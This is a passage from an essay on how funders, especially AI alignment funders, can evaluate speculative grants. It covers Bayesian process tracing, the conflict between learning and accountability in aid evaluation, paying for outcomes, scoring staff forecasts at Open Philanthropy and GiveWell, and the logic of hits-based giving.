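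The smallest effect worth claiming is harder to state. By the foundation's valuation, the grant has to raise the chance of impact by at least two percentage points to be worth making. No design document can show whether the increase was two points or half a point. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* acknowledges that the method cannot estimate a program's net effect, and Raimondo, in *Process Tracing*, says process tracing answers how and why a program worked rather than how much impact it had.

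The team can partly avoid this problem by stating the effect as a length of time. Documents could contradict the claim "Without our paper, the developer would have had no comparable check for at least another year." They might show that the developer had planned a check for the following spring before the paper appeared, or that another laboratory released an equally good method four months later. Either finding would make the claim false, even if the developer had used the team's paper.

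Foundations that make many similar grants can measure the size of the effect directly, using a numerical version of Hayek's pattern predictions. Suppose a foundation makes 40 grants for safety tools and claims that a grant raises the chance that a large developer will use the tool within three years from 10% to 25%. If the claim is right, the foundation should see about ten adoptions, compared with about four if the grants make no difference. It commits to treating seven or more adoptions as support for the claim and six or fewer as failure.

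| Result | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if the grants make no difference | A 30% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven or more adoptions | 0.90 | 0.10 | 80% |
| Six or fewer | 0.10 | 0.90 | 4% |

Nobody has to predict which of the 40 will succeed, but the calculation treats them as independent, and one new law could make them all more or less likely to succeed. The calculation also depends on the 10% baseline. The foundation could estimate that from applicants it turned down, but if they were weaker than the ones it funded, the baseline will be too low and the grants will look more effective than they are.

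Finally, the foundation and the team should agree on a result that would end the funding. If the officer finds no design document and the staff deny any influence, and these results are independent, her probability for the claim falls from 30% to about 8%. The foundation could say at the start that it will not renew a grant whose main claim has dropped below 10%. Because money depends on the test, the test should use records that the team can't easily arrange, such as the developer's own dated documents, and the officer should ask for them herself. Recording forecasts when the grant is made helps for the same reason.

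### Telling a revision from a rescue

Any theory of change will need revising over several years of work, and a team that never revised its theory would not be learning. But a theory revised after every disappointment always fits the facts, which is the difficulty with NPC's living document.

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a test for this around 1970. He thought scientists were entitled to protect the central ideas of a research program by changing the assumptions around them, as the astronomers who predicted Neptune did. A revision is *progressive* if it predicts something the old version did not and researchers then find at least some of it. A program is *degenerating* if its defenders only adjust it to fit facts they already have. The prediction of Neptune passes this test. Vulcan was also a new prediction, but nobody found it.

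Suppose no developer has adopted the detector by the end of 2028. The team might say that adoption depends on a complex ecosystem, but that explanation yields no new prediction. Or it might say that developers rejected the software because each run took two days, and predict that at least two of those who tried it will adopt a version that takes an hour. The team can build that version in a few months. The second explanation gains some support if at least two of those developers adopt the faster version, and fails if they don't.

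The test also stops the officer from counting evidence twice. The team designed its explanation about slow software to fit the 2028 failure, so that failure can't be evidence for the explanation. Only results from the faster version can raise her confidence.

Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating research program. Such a program can recover, so he thought people could honestly stay with it if they kept a public record of its failures. But he also thought research foundations should refuse to fund it. A funder that follows this advice has to set its own deadline, and it can use the end dates in the grant agreement.

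### A toolkit and a city strategy in Amman

Befani describes an evaluation in which she and Stefano D'Errico of IIED had to revise a claim of this kind. IIED had produced a toolkit for analyzing a city in a crisis, and the initial idea was that it had influenced the city government of Amman, in Jordan. Early interviews narrowed this to the city's resilience strategy. The evaluators then checked the dates and found that the claim was false as first worded, because IIED had published the toolkit a month after the city published its strategy.

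The evaluators then learned that an aid organization, the IRC, had used a draft of the toolkit. The revised claim was that the draft had shaped the IRC's interview questions, that the IRC had used those questions in research for a set of recommendations, and that the city had put the recommendations into its strategy. The evaluators gave each link a starting probability of 50% and looked for evidence on it.

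| Link | What they found | Chance if true | Chance if false | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The draft shaped the interview questions | Apparently copied text in 11 of 15 sets of questions | 0.05 to 0.50 | 0.00001 to 0.0005 | 99% or more |
| The IRC used the questions in its research | Someone last opened the files at about the time fieldwork began | 0.75 | 0.20 | 79% |
| The recommendations shaped the strategy | About 650 identical words | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 99.9% |

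The revision passes Lakatos's test on the two outer links. The new account required at least a general likeness between documents that the evaluators had not yet compared. It did not require copied text, but they found some, which would have been very unlikely without any influence. They could also rule out that the recommendations had copied the strategy, because the draft of the strategy from before the research didn't contain the passage. Even if a 650-word coincidence were a hundred times as likely as they assumed, their confidence in that link would still be 91%.

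The middle link is weaker. Copying between the interview questions and the recommendations would have been strong evidence, but the evaluators found none and used the file dates instead. The 79% accounts for the dates but not the failed search. Assuming, say, a 30% chance of finding copied text if the claim is true and almost no chance if it is false, the failed search would lower the figure to about 72%. Starting the link at the officer's 30% instead of 50% would lower it further, to about 53%. The claim as a whole can't be more probable than this link.

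Even if all three links held, the IRC might have reached the same recommendations with other questions, since the toolkit supplied templates for questions and the recommendations appear to be the IRC's original work. The evaluation gives good reason to think that the draft was used in the process, but almost no basis for saying how different the strategy would have been without it.

### Where the numbers can mislead

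The officer chose the figures 0.4 and 0.05 by judgment, and another officer might have chosen others. Befani suggests using verbal levels of confidence that stand for ranges. Suppose the officer is "highly confident" that she would find no design document if the claim were false, which puts the chance of finding one between 0.05 and 0.15. Suppose she is only "more confident than not" that she would find none if the claim were true, which puts the chance between 0.3 and 0.5. Finding the document would then raise her confidence in the claim from 30% to somewhere between 46% and 81%. That still supports the claim, but reporting only "77%" would be falsely precise, as was the 3.1% from the five-step chain.

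Probabilities can come from groups of experts or from simulations instead of one person's guess. Among the formal methods for collecting expert estimates, Befani favors SHELF, which lets experts discuss freely, though she says she has not fully tested it in evaluations. For some complex systems, researchers can simulate the probabilities. In one of her cases, researchers modeled a flu epidemic in which people decided whether to protect themselves based on what those around them did. They ran the model with vaccines that protected 80%, 90% or 100% of those who took them. The share of people ever infected was 27.5% or less in 53% of runs with the perfect vaccine, 9% with the middle one and none with the weakest. Observing such a share would raise the probability that the vaccine was the perfect one from one in three to about 85%. The claim was testable despite the feedback between people, but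 the figures are only as accurate as the model, and nobody has a comparable model of how AI developers choose their tools.

Evaluators may also have an interest in the answer. Three of the four people who wrote up the Uganda case (Befani, D'Errico and colleagues) worked at IIED, which led the network they were evaluating. Befani warns that people who want a claim confirmed tend to set both probabilities too low. This makes failing to find the evidence less damaging to the claim, and finding it more convincing. If the team hired its own evaluator, that person might put the chance of finding the document at 0.2 instead of 0.4 if the claim is true, and at 0.01 instead of 0.05 if it is false. Finding the document would then raise the claim's probability to 90% instead of 77%, and not finding it would lower the probability to 26% instead of 21%. Publishing these estimates lets critics object to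 them, but someone independent has to check them.

Developers keep most design documents secret. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the developer will let the officer search its files, whether or not the claim is true. Any document she finds is still as strong evidence as before, but coming back with nothing now lowers her 30% estimate only to 26%, because she may not have been allowed to look. She learns nothing about the claim from a refusal, so she should record it separately from a search that found nothing. She can make access more likely by making it a condition of any partnership between the team and a developer before the work starts.

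The hardest rival explanation to allow for is one that nobody has thought of. Suppose the developer's engineers use software that adds related papers to every design document automatically. If this explanation was 10% likely beforehand, with that 10% taken from the other rivals, and had a 0.35 chance of producing the citation, finding the document should have raised the claim's probability only to 65%. Befani and Mayne say that an evaluator who has tested all the plausible explanations can treat the surviving one as the clear winner, though they add that few evaluations will get that far. Even then, the evaluator can test only the explanations they have thought of.

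Befani's account of a fall in deforestation in Brazil after 2008 shows that evaluators can too easily dismiss rival explanations, even ones they have named. The evaluators credited stricter enforcement, limits on credit and agreements with slaughterhouses. They rejected cheaper beef as an explanation because deforestation had tended to be higher in years when prices were lower, whereas cheaper beef should have reduced it. They also rejected temperature and rainfall, because neither was significantly correlated with deforestation between 2005 and 2019. But with fifteen yearly figures, a modest effect of the weather could easily go undetected or be masked by the changes in policy.

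The officer can add a row to her table for "something we have not thought of", give it about 10%, and assume that it would produce the design document fairly often. Before she contacts the developer, she should also ask someone who opposed the grant to add rival explanations to the list.

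## Learning and accountability in funder evaluation

The agreement between the foundation and the detector team works only if the program officer hears about failures, and the team will often be the first to know. She wants to hear about them for learning, so she can decide what to do next, and for accountability, so the foundation can judge how the team used its money. Aid agencies usually say their evaluations are for both learning and accountability, but evaluators have argued for decades about whether evaluations can serve both purposes.

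### Why a team might keep quiet

Suppose the team discovers in month 12 that its detector does not work on commercial models. If the team tells the officer, the foundation can spend the remaining $500,000 on a better method or a different team. But if the officer renews grants by checking milestones, the team may lose its next grant by reporting honestly.

Suppose the team expects a 70% chance of renewal if the funder never learns of the failure and a 20% chance if the team reports it. The team also thinks there is a 30% chance that the funder would find out about an unreported failure, and that she would then certainly refuse to renew. Hiding the failure therefore gives a 49% chance of renewal (0.7 × 0.7), so the team does better by hiding it than by reporting it.

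The officer could be more forgiving and raise the chance of renewal after an honest report above 49%. She could also check more. If she were 72% likely to discover a hidden failure, a team that kept quiet would have just under a 20% chance of renewal, so it would do better to report. Forgiveness alone is risky because a team that had done nothing all year could also send an honest report. These figures are invented and leave out the team's conscience, but they show that some checking can make honest reporting the team's better option.

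Learning and accountability also call for different evaluations. Reinertsen, Bjørkdahl and McNeill (2017), in *Confronting the Contradiction*, quote Basil Cracknell, who argued in 1996 that evaluations for accountability need random samples and independent evaluators, while evaluations for learning need to look at problem projects and involve the agency's own staff. If the foundation can afford to evaluate eight of its 40 grants, a random eight will give a fair picture of the whole. It will learn more from the eight that went most wrong, but they will make its record look worse than it is. ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, says that an evaluator has to stay independent of a program but be involved enough to understand it.

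### What researchers found inside aid agencies

Reinertsen and colleagues began with the hypothesis that accountability itself impedes learning. They read 20 evaluation reports from Sweden and Norway, chosen to cover a long period, and interviewed seven senior evaluation officials.

The reports were good at establishing what had happened and assigning praise or blame, which serves accountability. Their recommendations were weaker, since most followed only loosely from the analysis and ignored local conditions described as important in the same report. Outside consultants did most of the writing, which kept the evaluations independent, but the people who learned the most had no responsibility for applying the lessons. Officials said few of their colleagues had time to read the reports. People who took part in an evaluation learned from it, but their lessons seldom became what one official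 called "big learning" across the agency.

Reinertsen and colleagues summed this up as "Learning is crowded out by accountability", a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They had already softened their hypothesis from incompatibility to a trade-off, and their later article, *Accountability versus learning in aid evaluation*, also concludes that pursuing both purposes involves trade-offs. They prompted the officials with the hypothesis, which may have drawn out examples that fitted it. They did not interview the people whose projects were evaluated, who would know most about hiding failures. The weakness in the reports persisted for forty years in two countries that organized evaluation differently. That could mean the dual purpose causes it, but busy officials might equally ignore long reports written only for learning.

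Studies of German aid come closer to the problem of hiding. Esser and Janus (2023), in *How are accountability and organisational learning related?*, analyzed what employees of GIZ and KfW, Germany's two main development organizations, told them. The employees saw the federal bureaucracy as an audience that expected a coherent story, however messy the work was. They managed impressions on a "frontstage" and shielded a "backstage" from scrutiny. Employees who get better at this learn mainly about their audience. Dörrbecker's *Learning from KfW's ex-post evaluations?* draws on interviews with 13 selected experts and argues that conflicting objectives can limit the usefulness of KfW's evaluations of finished projects. OECD reviewers found that Germany used information on results for accountability and communication, but not yet enough for strategy and learning.

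Reinertsen and colleagues quote a similar conclusion from the World Bank's evaluation group about the Bank's self-evaluations. Staff had to produce ratings that the Bank could add up in scorecards, which limited what anyone could learn from the evaluations.

These studies agree, but they are qualitative, and none estimates how much more an agency would learn if it had to account for less. Honig's data on 9,312 aid projects support the general worry about control, but he measured project outcomes, not learning. Janus and Esser (2025) propose in *How do foreign aid agencies learn?* that learning also depends on how individuals acquire knowledge, on social practices and on an agency's political surroundings. If so, an agency could drop its scorecards and still learn little.

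### Guijt's case that the conflict is overstated

Guijt (2010) wrote in *Exploding the myth of incompatibility between accountability and learning* that the "tug-of-war between learning and accountability is nonsensical." She thinks nobody can understand how effective a program is without both. According to the publisher's summary of the chapter, people find the two irreconcilable when they take accountability to mean reporting on deliverables fixed in advance. Under that definition, every change of plan looks like a failure to deliver. If accountability instead meant explaining what a team tried, what happened and why it changed course, the team could report a failure and still meet its obligations.

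In a passage quoted by the website CNXUS, Guijt acknowledges that the tensions between learning and accountability are "alive and kicking", and that agencies' official support for learning often conflicts with their protocols and accounting systems. Her disagreement with Reinertsen and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks. She argues that agencies could avoid the conflict, and Reinertsen and colleagues report that in practice agencies have not. Neither side has shown whether agencies that adopted her broader definition received more honest reports.

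Reinertsen and colleagues also cite Alnoor Ebrahim, who distinguishes accountability to donors, to peers and to the people a program serves. He argues that learning fits well with the last two but not with accountability to donors. The detector team answers to its funder, so by his argument its accountability does not fit well with learning.

Professionals also disagree about whether evaluation can serve both accountability and learning. At a panel described in EBA's *An exploration into accountability and learning in evaluation*, the scholar Evert Vedung called the two purposes incompatible, and the head of evaluation at Norad, Norway's aid agency, disagreed. His Swedish counterpart thought they could not be separated, because both go on at once at different levels of the system. Kogen (2018), in *What have we learned here?*, questioned their place as the "twin pillars" of aid policy. Picciotto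 (2018), in *Accountability and learning in development evaluation*, reads her as objecting that agencies treat the two as one and so push learning aside. Holtrop, Hessels and Prins argue in *Evaluative Inquiry IV* that research evaluations take so much effort that they might as well serve both purposes.

A Norad note records an argument that is hard to dispute: an evaluation must report results truthfully to be useful for learning. If the detector team tells itself that its software works on commercial models when it doesn't, the team will spend the second year improving the wrong thing. Learning and accountability both need accurate information, and they differ mainly in what happens to the person who supplies it.

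### Paying for outcomes and ignoring the plan

One way to combine learning and accountability is to leave the plan to the people doing the work and judge them on outcomes. Barder and Ramalingam defended this as a consequence of complexity in *If development is complex, is the results agenda bunk?* Drawing on evolution, they argued that an aid program needs variation to adapt, along with a "fitness function" that tells good changes from bad ones and selection that spreads the good ones. The detector team can try three versions of its software, but it can't choose between them without some measure of which is better. Barder and Ramalingam concluded that complexity makes measuring results more important.

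This is a strong reply to anyone who cites complexity as a reason not to measure. But it shows only that the people who are adapting need a measure, which they could keep to themselves. Barder and Ramalingam went further by attaching money to the measure, through two proposals from the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington.

Under Cash on Delivery, a donor pays for outcomes that an independent party has verified. The donor does not prescribe activities or a logframe, or trace its money through the system. The recipient can experiment freely, and money moves toward whatever works. Barder and Ramalingam thought it futile for donors to speculate about how much would have changed without them. Under development impact bonds, private investors put up the money, and their return depends on the results.

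Under Cash on Delivery, a funder would pay a prize if a team got two of the ten largest developers to run the detector by the end of 2028. By the officer's figures, the chance of that is 18%, so a team that spent $1 million of its own money would need a prize of about $5.6 million ($1 million / 0.18) to break even on average.

| Over 100 such projects | Ordinary grants | Cash on Delivery |
|---|---|---|
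| Projects that the foundation pays | 100 at $1 million | 18 at $5.6 million |
| Paid projects that made a difference | 20 | 10 |
| Share of the money that went to work that made no difference | 80% | 44% |

Cash on Delivery would target the foundation's money better at about the same total cost. But 44% of the money would still go to teams whose work made no difference, and ten teams whose work helped would get nothing because they missed the deadline.

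In comments on the post, Marcus Leroy asked how results could justify aid to taxpayers if donors refuse to ask what would have happened without it. He also asked how poor countries would pay for experiments before any money arrived, and how soon they would be tempted to get results by any means. Gyuri Fritsche, who designs results-based health programs, wrote that they take detailed planning and that poor design is the main reason they disappoint.

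The foundation could partly answer the attribution objection by estimating how many adoptions it would expect anyway and paying only for those above that number. Leroy's point about money is harder to answer for a small research team, which can't advance itself $1 million. An investor could advance the money, but would probably want plans and progress reports, which would bring back the paperwork that Cash on Delivery removed. A team with $5.6 million at stake also has a strong incentive to arrange a token run of the detector, just as people game other measures that become targets.

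Mark Moran's objection bears most directly on emergent impact. He wrote that in adaptive work, unplanned outcomes often become more important than planned ones, and asked what to tell financiers who paid for A and received some of A with a lot of B, C and D. If no developer adopted the detector, but the team found that a common training method makes models deceptive and developers stopped using that method, the foundation would owe nothing for what might be the best result.

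The foundation could write a broader contract and pay for any fall in deception, but verification would then be much harder. If it let a panel reward unexpected benefits, it would again be giving credit after the event. Shutt (2016), in *Towards an Alternative Development Management Paradigm?*, reports that carefully tailored payment-by-results schemes can create opportunities in some cases, but that preliminary findings suggest schemes often focus on the wrong results. Cash on Delivery therefore suits cases where the foundation can name the outcome, an outsider can count it, and the recipient has money to start with.

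### Judging a team by what it learns

Harry Jones proposed nearly the reverse in a 2011 working paper for the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank. RealKM's *Taking responsibility for complexity (section 3.2.6)* reprints the relevant passage. Jones treats a program as a set of hypotheses to be tested as part of the job. He argues that funders should not judge people solely on outcomes, which are often outside any one actor's control. He says funders should send support and expertise when a project starts to fall behind, and back a broad range of options before concentrating on those that work. He also passes on a suggestion that an agency have several independent decision centers, any one of which could approve a project.

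There is a good statistical reason to agree with him about outcomes. Suppose careful teams get two developers to adopt their software 20% of the time and careless teams 10% of the time. The officer can't tell which kind of team she has, so she starts with a 50% chance that it is careful. Suppose also that 90% of careful teams and 40% of careless ones have, by month 12, tested their software on a commercial model and reported the result, good or bad.

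| What she observes | If the team is careful | If it is careless | Her 50% that it is careful becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adoption by the deadline | 0.80 | 0.90 | 47% |
| Adoption by the deadline | 0.20 | 0.10 | 67% |
| No test reported by month 12 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 14% |
| A test reported by month 12 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 69% |

A funder can learn almost nothing about a team from its failure to achieve an outcome, so punishing that failure would mostly frighten good teams into hiding failures. The funder can learn a lot from a missing test report, and the team can't blame a complex ecosystem for it.

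Learning is easier to fake than adoption. If the foundation rewards learning, teams will make a show of it, as German aid staff did with coherence. The foundation could ask each team for a dated record of which assumption it tested, what it found, what it changed and what it now predicts. The prediction is the hardest part to fake because it can turn out to be wrong.

A careful team could also keep good records for ten years without affecting a single deployed system. Jones advises funders only against judging people by outcomes alone, and he admits that the evidence for setting learning goals on complex tasks is inconclusive. His case study is the decentralized health system that Brazil set up after its 1988 constitution made health care a right. Municipalities tried ideas such as employing community members as auxiliary health workers, and the passage credits this experimentation with much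 of the system's success. It makes no comparison with a more centralized system, so this claim is hard to check.

The Swedish official's remark about levels suggests a division of labor. The officer could judge each team on its learning record, while the foundation's board judges her on the combined outcomes of all 40 grants, where luck matters less. But this would give her the motive to hide failures.

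### Forecasts recorded with the grant

A funder can also ask its staff to write down, before it pays out a grant, what they expect to happen and how likely it is. This serves accountability because the forecast is fixed and can turn out wrong. The grantee can still change its plan, and a low forecast acknowledges in advance that the project may fail, so no one has broken a promise if staff gave adoption an 18% chance and it does not happen.

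Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, has published the results of scoring its staff's predictions. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 predictions that staff had made by March 2022. One gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by January 2018. Of the total, 1,345 had come due, and staff had scored 743 of those as true or false.

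Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%.

Slides that Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, presented at a workshop break the score into three parts:

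Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

Miscalibration measures how far the stated probabilities are from what happened. If events that staff called 70% likely happen 60% of the time, that group adds the square of 0.1 to the miscalibration. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. It is zero if the events in every group happen equally often. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen overall, and is highest, at 0.25, when half of them do. About 51% of the events Open Philanthropy forecast happened.

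Three invented officers show how the parts interact. Each makes 20 forecasts, and 10 of the events happen.

| Forecaster | Stated probability and result | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 10 of 20 happen | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Informed and modest | 70%: 7 of 10 happen; 30%: 3 of 10 happen | 0 | 0.040 | 0.210 |
| Informed and overconfident | 90%: 7 of 10 happen; 10%: 3 of 10 happen | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.250 |
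| Open Philanthropy | 743 predictions | 0.004 | 0.037 | 0.217 |

The overconfident officer knows as much as the modest one but loses the whole benefit of that knowledge by overstating it. Open Philanthropy's staff were much like the modest officer. They could roughly separate events with a 70% chance from those with a 30% chance, and their forecasts didn't overstate this limited ability. Prieto reports a colleague's guess that resolution is low because staff do little research for each forecast and produce most of them in seconds or minutes.

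For comparison, untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study, scored 0.21, and the combined forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus averaged 0.150. Prieto warns that these forecasters answered different questions and could update their answers.

Staff did worst when they were nearly certain. Events they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time. There were just eight of these predictions, so presumably five came true. If each had a 95% chance of coming true, three or more would fail only about 1 time in 170. The overconfidence is probably real, but eight cases are too few to tell how large it is.

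A reader of the copy that Open Philanthropy posted on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that several other groups of predictions also leaned toward overconfidence. Someone with the data replied after fitting a straight line to the results. A well-calibrated forecaster's line has a slope of 1, and the estimated slope ranged from 0.77 to just under 1, which suggests the forecasts were somewhat too extreme overall.

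GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends grants to them, found a similar pattern. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 that GiveWell researchers made between 2021 and 2023. Events they thought likely happened a little less often than they expected, and events they thought unlikely happened a little more often. For example, events they gave a 17% chance on average happened 25% of the time. GiveWell called the overall score reasonable without giving a figure, and said it planned to repeat the analysis every year.

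GiveWell's staff learned more from the forecasts they could not score than from the ones they could. In January 2022 they gave a 60% chance that, by April 2023, they would estimate a safe-water program to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. They had too little new data to update the estimate by then, so they could not score the forecast. They concluded that they and the organizations they fund are often too optimistic about timelines, which is useful to know when setting a deadline for a grantee.

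### Who scores the forecasts

At Open Philanthropy, the person who made a prediction usually scored it too, often after asking the grantee what had happened. Prieto says staff may pick easy questions or resolve ambiguous ones in their own favor without noticing. Staff beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.033 per prediction, or about 24.5 points over 743 predictions. Marking a failed 80% prediction as true improves its score from 0.64 to 0.04. Forty-one such mistakes, about one in every eighteen predictions, would account for the whole advantage, though nobody has shown that staff made them.

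The record also leaves out another 487 predictions that had come due but had not been scored, mostly because staff wait until a grant comes up for renewal. If those had an average score of 0.30, the staff's overall record would be no better than always forecasting 50%. Forecasts of 72% would average 0.30 if they came true half the time, so the unscored predictions would have to be bad, but not absurdly bad, to pull the record down that far.

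Having outsiders score the predictions would help, but Prieto notes that some grants are confidential, that the questions often make sense only to someone who knows the grant, and that outsiders who make heavy demands on grantees could damage the funder's relations with them. Prieto is also "very scared of Goodhart's Law", the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people are judged by it.

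Outsiders could check a random sample of the scores instead of all of them. If 41 of the 743 scores were wrong, a random sample of 74 would include at least one of them about 99% of the time. Checking only those 74 would disturb few grantees, and staff would have reason to be careful with every score if they knew any of them might be checked. GiveWell publishes the forecasts for its grants and has posted some on Metaculus for the public to forecast too.

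### What a good score leaves open

Open Philanthropy says it makes forecasts partly because impact is hard to measure. Its staff may never know whether a grant caused a grantee to succeed, but they can check whether the events they predicted happened about as often as they forecast. How much they can learn from this check depends on what they predicted.

| Prediction at Open Philanthropy | What remains unknown if it comes true |
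|---|---|
| The grantee will hire analysts and support staff within three months | Whether the new staff achieve anything |
| The grantee will play a lead role in securing more than 20 pledges to stop using eggs from caged hens | Whether companies would have made the pledges anyway, and whether they keep them |
| Researchers will run a trial that deliberately exposes volunteers to COVID-19 | Whether the grant had anything to do with it |
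| We will want to renew the grant | Whether we are right to want to |

A funder could do very well on such predictions and still have no impact. An officer who gives the detector team a 95% chance of publishing a paper will usually be right, and that forecast counts as much toward the average score as one about deceptive models. Prieto similarly says that good foresight does not guarantee good decisions, because an event's probability is unrelated to its importance.

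The forecasts are also short-range. About half of Open Philanthropy's were for two years ahead or less, and only 13% were for four years ahead or more. The longer-range ones were no less accurate, but Prieto suspects that staff avoided long-range questions that looked hopeless. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to learn from old forecasts of ten years or more and found it difficult, partly because such forecasts are often vague and can be hard to check. A 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 didn't define "reliable". A 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 was precise, but the two sources for checking it gave substantially different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. A claim that the detector will make AI safer in 2040 would be both vague and hard to check.

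The officer could use forecasts to estimate impact if she made two for each applicant, one assuming the foundation funds the team and one assuming it does not. For the detector, she might write 18% and 10%. Only one of the two can be scored for any single team, but the foundation could score the "without" forecasts on the applicants it rejected. That would show whether her baselines can be trusted, at least for teams like those. But the forecasts would have to be very accurate. Open Philanthropy's stated probabilities were typically about 6 percentage points from the observed frequencies (the square root of 0.004), though some of that gap may be chance. An error that size is nearly as large as the 8-point effect she hopes to detect.

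Forecasts do help a funder decide which grants to study. Rick Davies, another commenter on Barder and Ramalingam's post, had reviewed four maternal and infant health projects in Indonesia between 2006 and 2010. Each ran in many districts, with different implementation and results, but the logframes treated each project as uniform. He proposed ranking the districts by expected success and again by actual success, then studying those whose rank changed most. The foundation could do the same with its 40 grants. If a team that she thought had little chance changed how developers train their models, it would be among the first to be studied, even though nobody had planned for that result.

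## What funders can learn from the results of speculative alignment grants

A foundation can study a surprising result only if it notices one. The detector team promised software, so a foundation could at least check whether developers used it. Many alignment grants pay for work further from any user, such as theory about systems that do not exist yet or training for new researchers. These grants usually aim to make a catastrophe caused by advanced AI less likely, but that catastrophe would come long after the grant, if at all, and might happen only once.

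The program officer would learn almost nothing about one grant even from the final outcome. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to reduce such risks, once proposed measuring impact in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of catastrophe. Suppose that chance is 10%, and a very good grant averts 100 micro-dooms, lowering it to 9.99%. If the catastrophe never happens, the likelihood ratio for "the grant worked" is 0.9001/0.9000, or 1.0001. If it does happen, the ratio is 0.999. The officer's 20% estimate that the grant worked stays at about 20% either way, so she has to judge the grant by something that happens sooner.

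### Adoption without effect

The early signs a funder can see are mostly signs of adoption, such as citations, users, new staff and money from other funders. But research can attract all of these and still have no effect on the problem, without anyone noticing. Some people in AI safety call this "hidden failure". They treat impact as adoption multiplied by effectiveness, and point out that a team can easily find out whether anyone uses its work but may never find out whether the work helps. A company can notice failure more easily because its customers stop paying.

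An adviser to large donors described a group that places people in government. The group reported that one of them had written a memo on an AI safety decision for the National Security Council. The administration ignored the memo's recommendation and did the opposite. An indicator that counted placements, or even memos, would have recorded a success.

Adoption is also weak evidence of whether the work did good or harm. Suppose the officer thinks a grant has a 20% chance of helping, a 15% chance of doing harm (for example, by giving developers false confidence) and a 65% chance of making no difference. Wide adoption is 50% likely if the work helps or does harm, and 10% likely if it makes no difference. When she sees wide adoption, her probability that the grant helped rises to 42%, and that it did harm to 31%. She has learned that the work probably matters, but the odds that it helped rather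 than did harm are still 4 to 3.

Some people in AI safety now cite Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, as giving a 49% chance that his own actions are making things worse. His actual remark, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, was less precise. He thought someone with a narrow aim might reasonably claim 60/40 odds of doing good, but for impact on the scale that draws most people to AI, he tended to think the odds were worse than 51/49 and would move closer to even as one learned more. He said he had to live with the possibility that his total impact would be negative, and in the same answer he called AI safety a great cause to work in. He was describing how hard it is to know whether an effect is good or bad, and the 49% figure makes this sound like an estimate.

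Odds that close to even would still change how funders calculate a grant's value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 10% chance of mattering, and if it matters, it does good 51% of the time and equally large harm 49%. Its net chance of success is 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2%. The good outcome would have to be worth $500 million for the grant to break even, ten times the value the foundation put on the detector team's impact.

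### Karnofsky's case for hits

The best-known defense of funding work with such poor odds is Karnofsky's "Hits-based Giving", published for Open Philanthropy in 2016. He would rate a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 early deaths the same as one with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, because both prevent 500 deaths on average. He was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail if its average benefit was high enough, and he suspected that a few enormous successes accounted for most of the good that philanthropy does.

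He gave three reasons to expect the long shots to do better overall. Some past long shots had very large benefits, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution in crop yields, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill. Philanthropists also have more freedom to fail than governments, which answer to voters, or companies, which need profits. And venture capitalists already work this way, backing many start-ups for the sake of the few that succeed.

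Karnofsky then listed sensible habits that he thought would screen out hits. Open Philanthropy would therefore not require strong evidence before funding something, defer to experts, or expect to justify its decisions fully in writing. He feared that if staff had to defend every grant to the public, they would avoid grants that were hard to justify briefly. He accepted that outsiders would often think Open Philanthropy overconfident and underinformed, and that they would sometimes be right.

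The historical argument is the weakest of the three. Karnofsky conceded in a footnote that his examples might suffer from survivorship bias, since people remember the bets that worked, but he argued that the philanthropists he cited would have been on a fairly short list of the most prominent ones even before their gifts. That narrows the pool of philanthropists, but each might have made hundreds of other grants, and nobody has counted the failures. He also said he picked the examples for the size of their impact, whether or not it was positive.

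### How many misses it would take

One failure hardly counts against a grant that its funder expected to fail, but a long run of failures can count against such grants if the funder has said how often it expects them to succeed. Karnofsky was open to a 90% chance of failure but did not give an expected success rate for the whole portfolio, so the 10% used here comes from his example.

If one grant in ten is a hit, the chance that ten grants produce none is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The chance of no hits first falls below 5% at 29 grants. The table compares this with a rival view that only one grant in fifty is a hit.

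| Misses in a row | Probability if 10% of grants are hits | Probability if 2% are hits | Odds in favor of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 82% | 2 to 1 |
| 20 | 12% | 67% | 5 to 1 |
| 29 | 4.7% | 56% | 12 to 1 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 36% | 71 to 1 |

If a board initially thought the two success rates were equally likely, it would be 92% sure that the lower rate was correct after 29 failed grants in a row. At $1 million each, those grants would have cost $29 million.

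A long run of misses refutes a claimed hit rate, but a defender can respond by lowering the rate and raising the size of the hits. In Karnofsky's example, a funder that lowers the rate from 10% to 2% has to claim that a hit prevents 25,000 deaths instead of 5,000, or the long shot is no longer as good as the safe grant. If the funder lowers the rate to one in a thousand, it will take about 3,000 straight misses before the probability of such a run falls below 5%. A funder therefore has to state both the rate and the size in advance, and no one has a good way to measure the size for alignment research.

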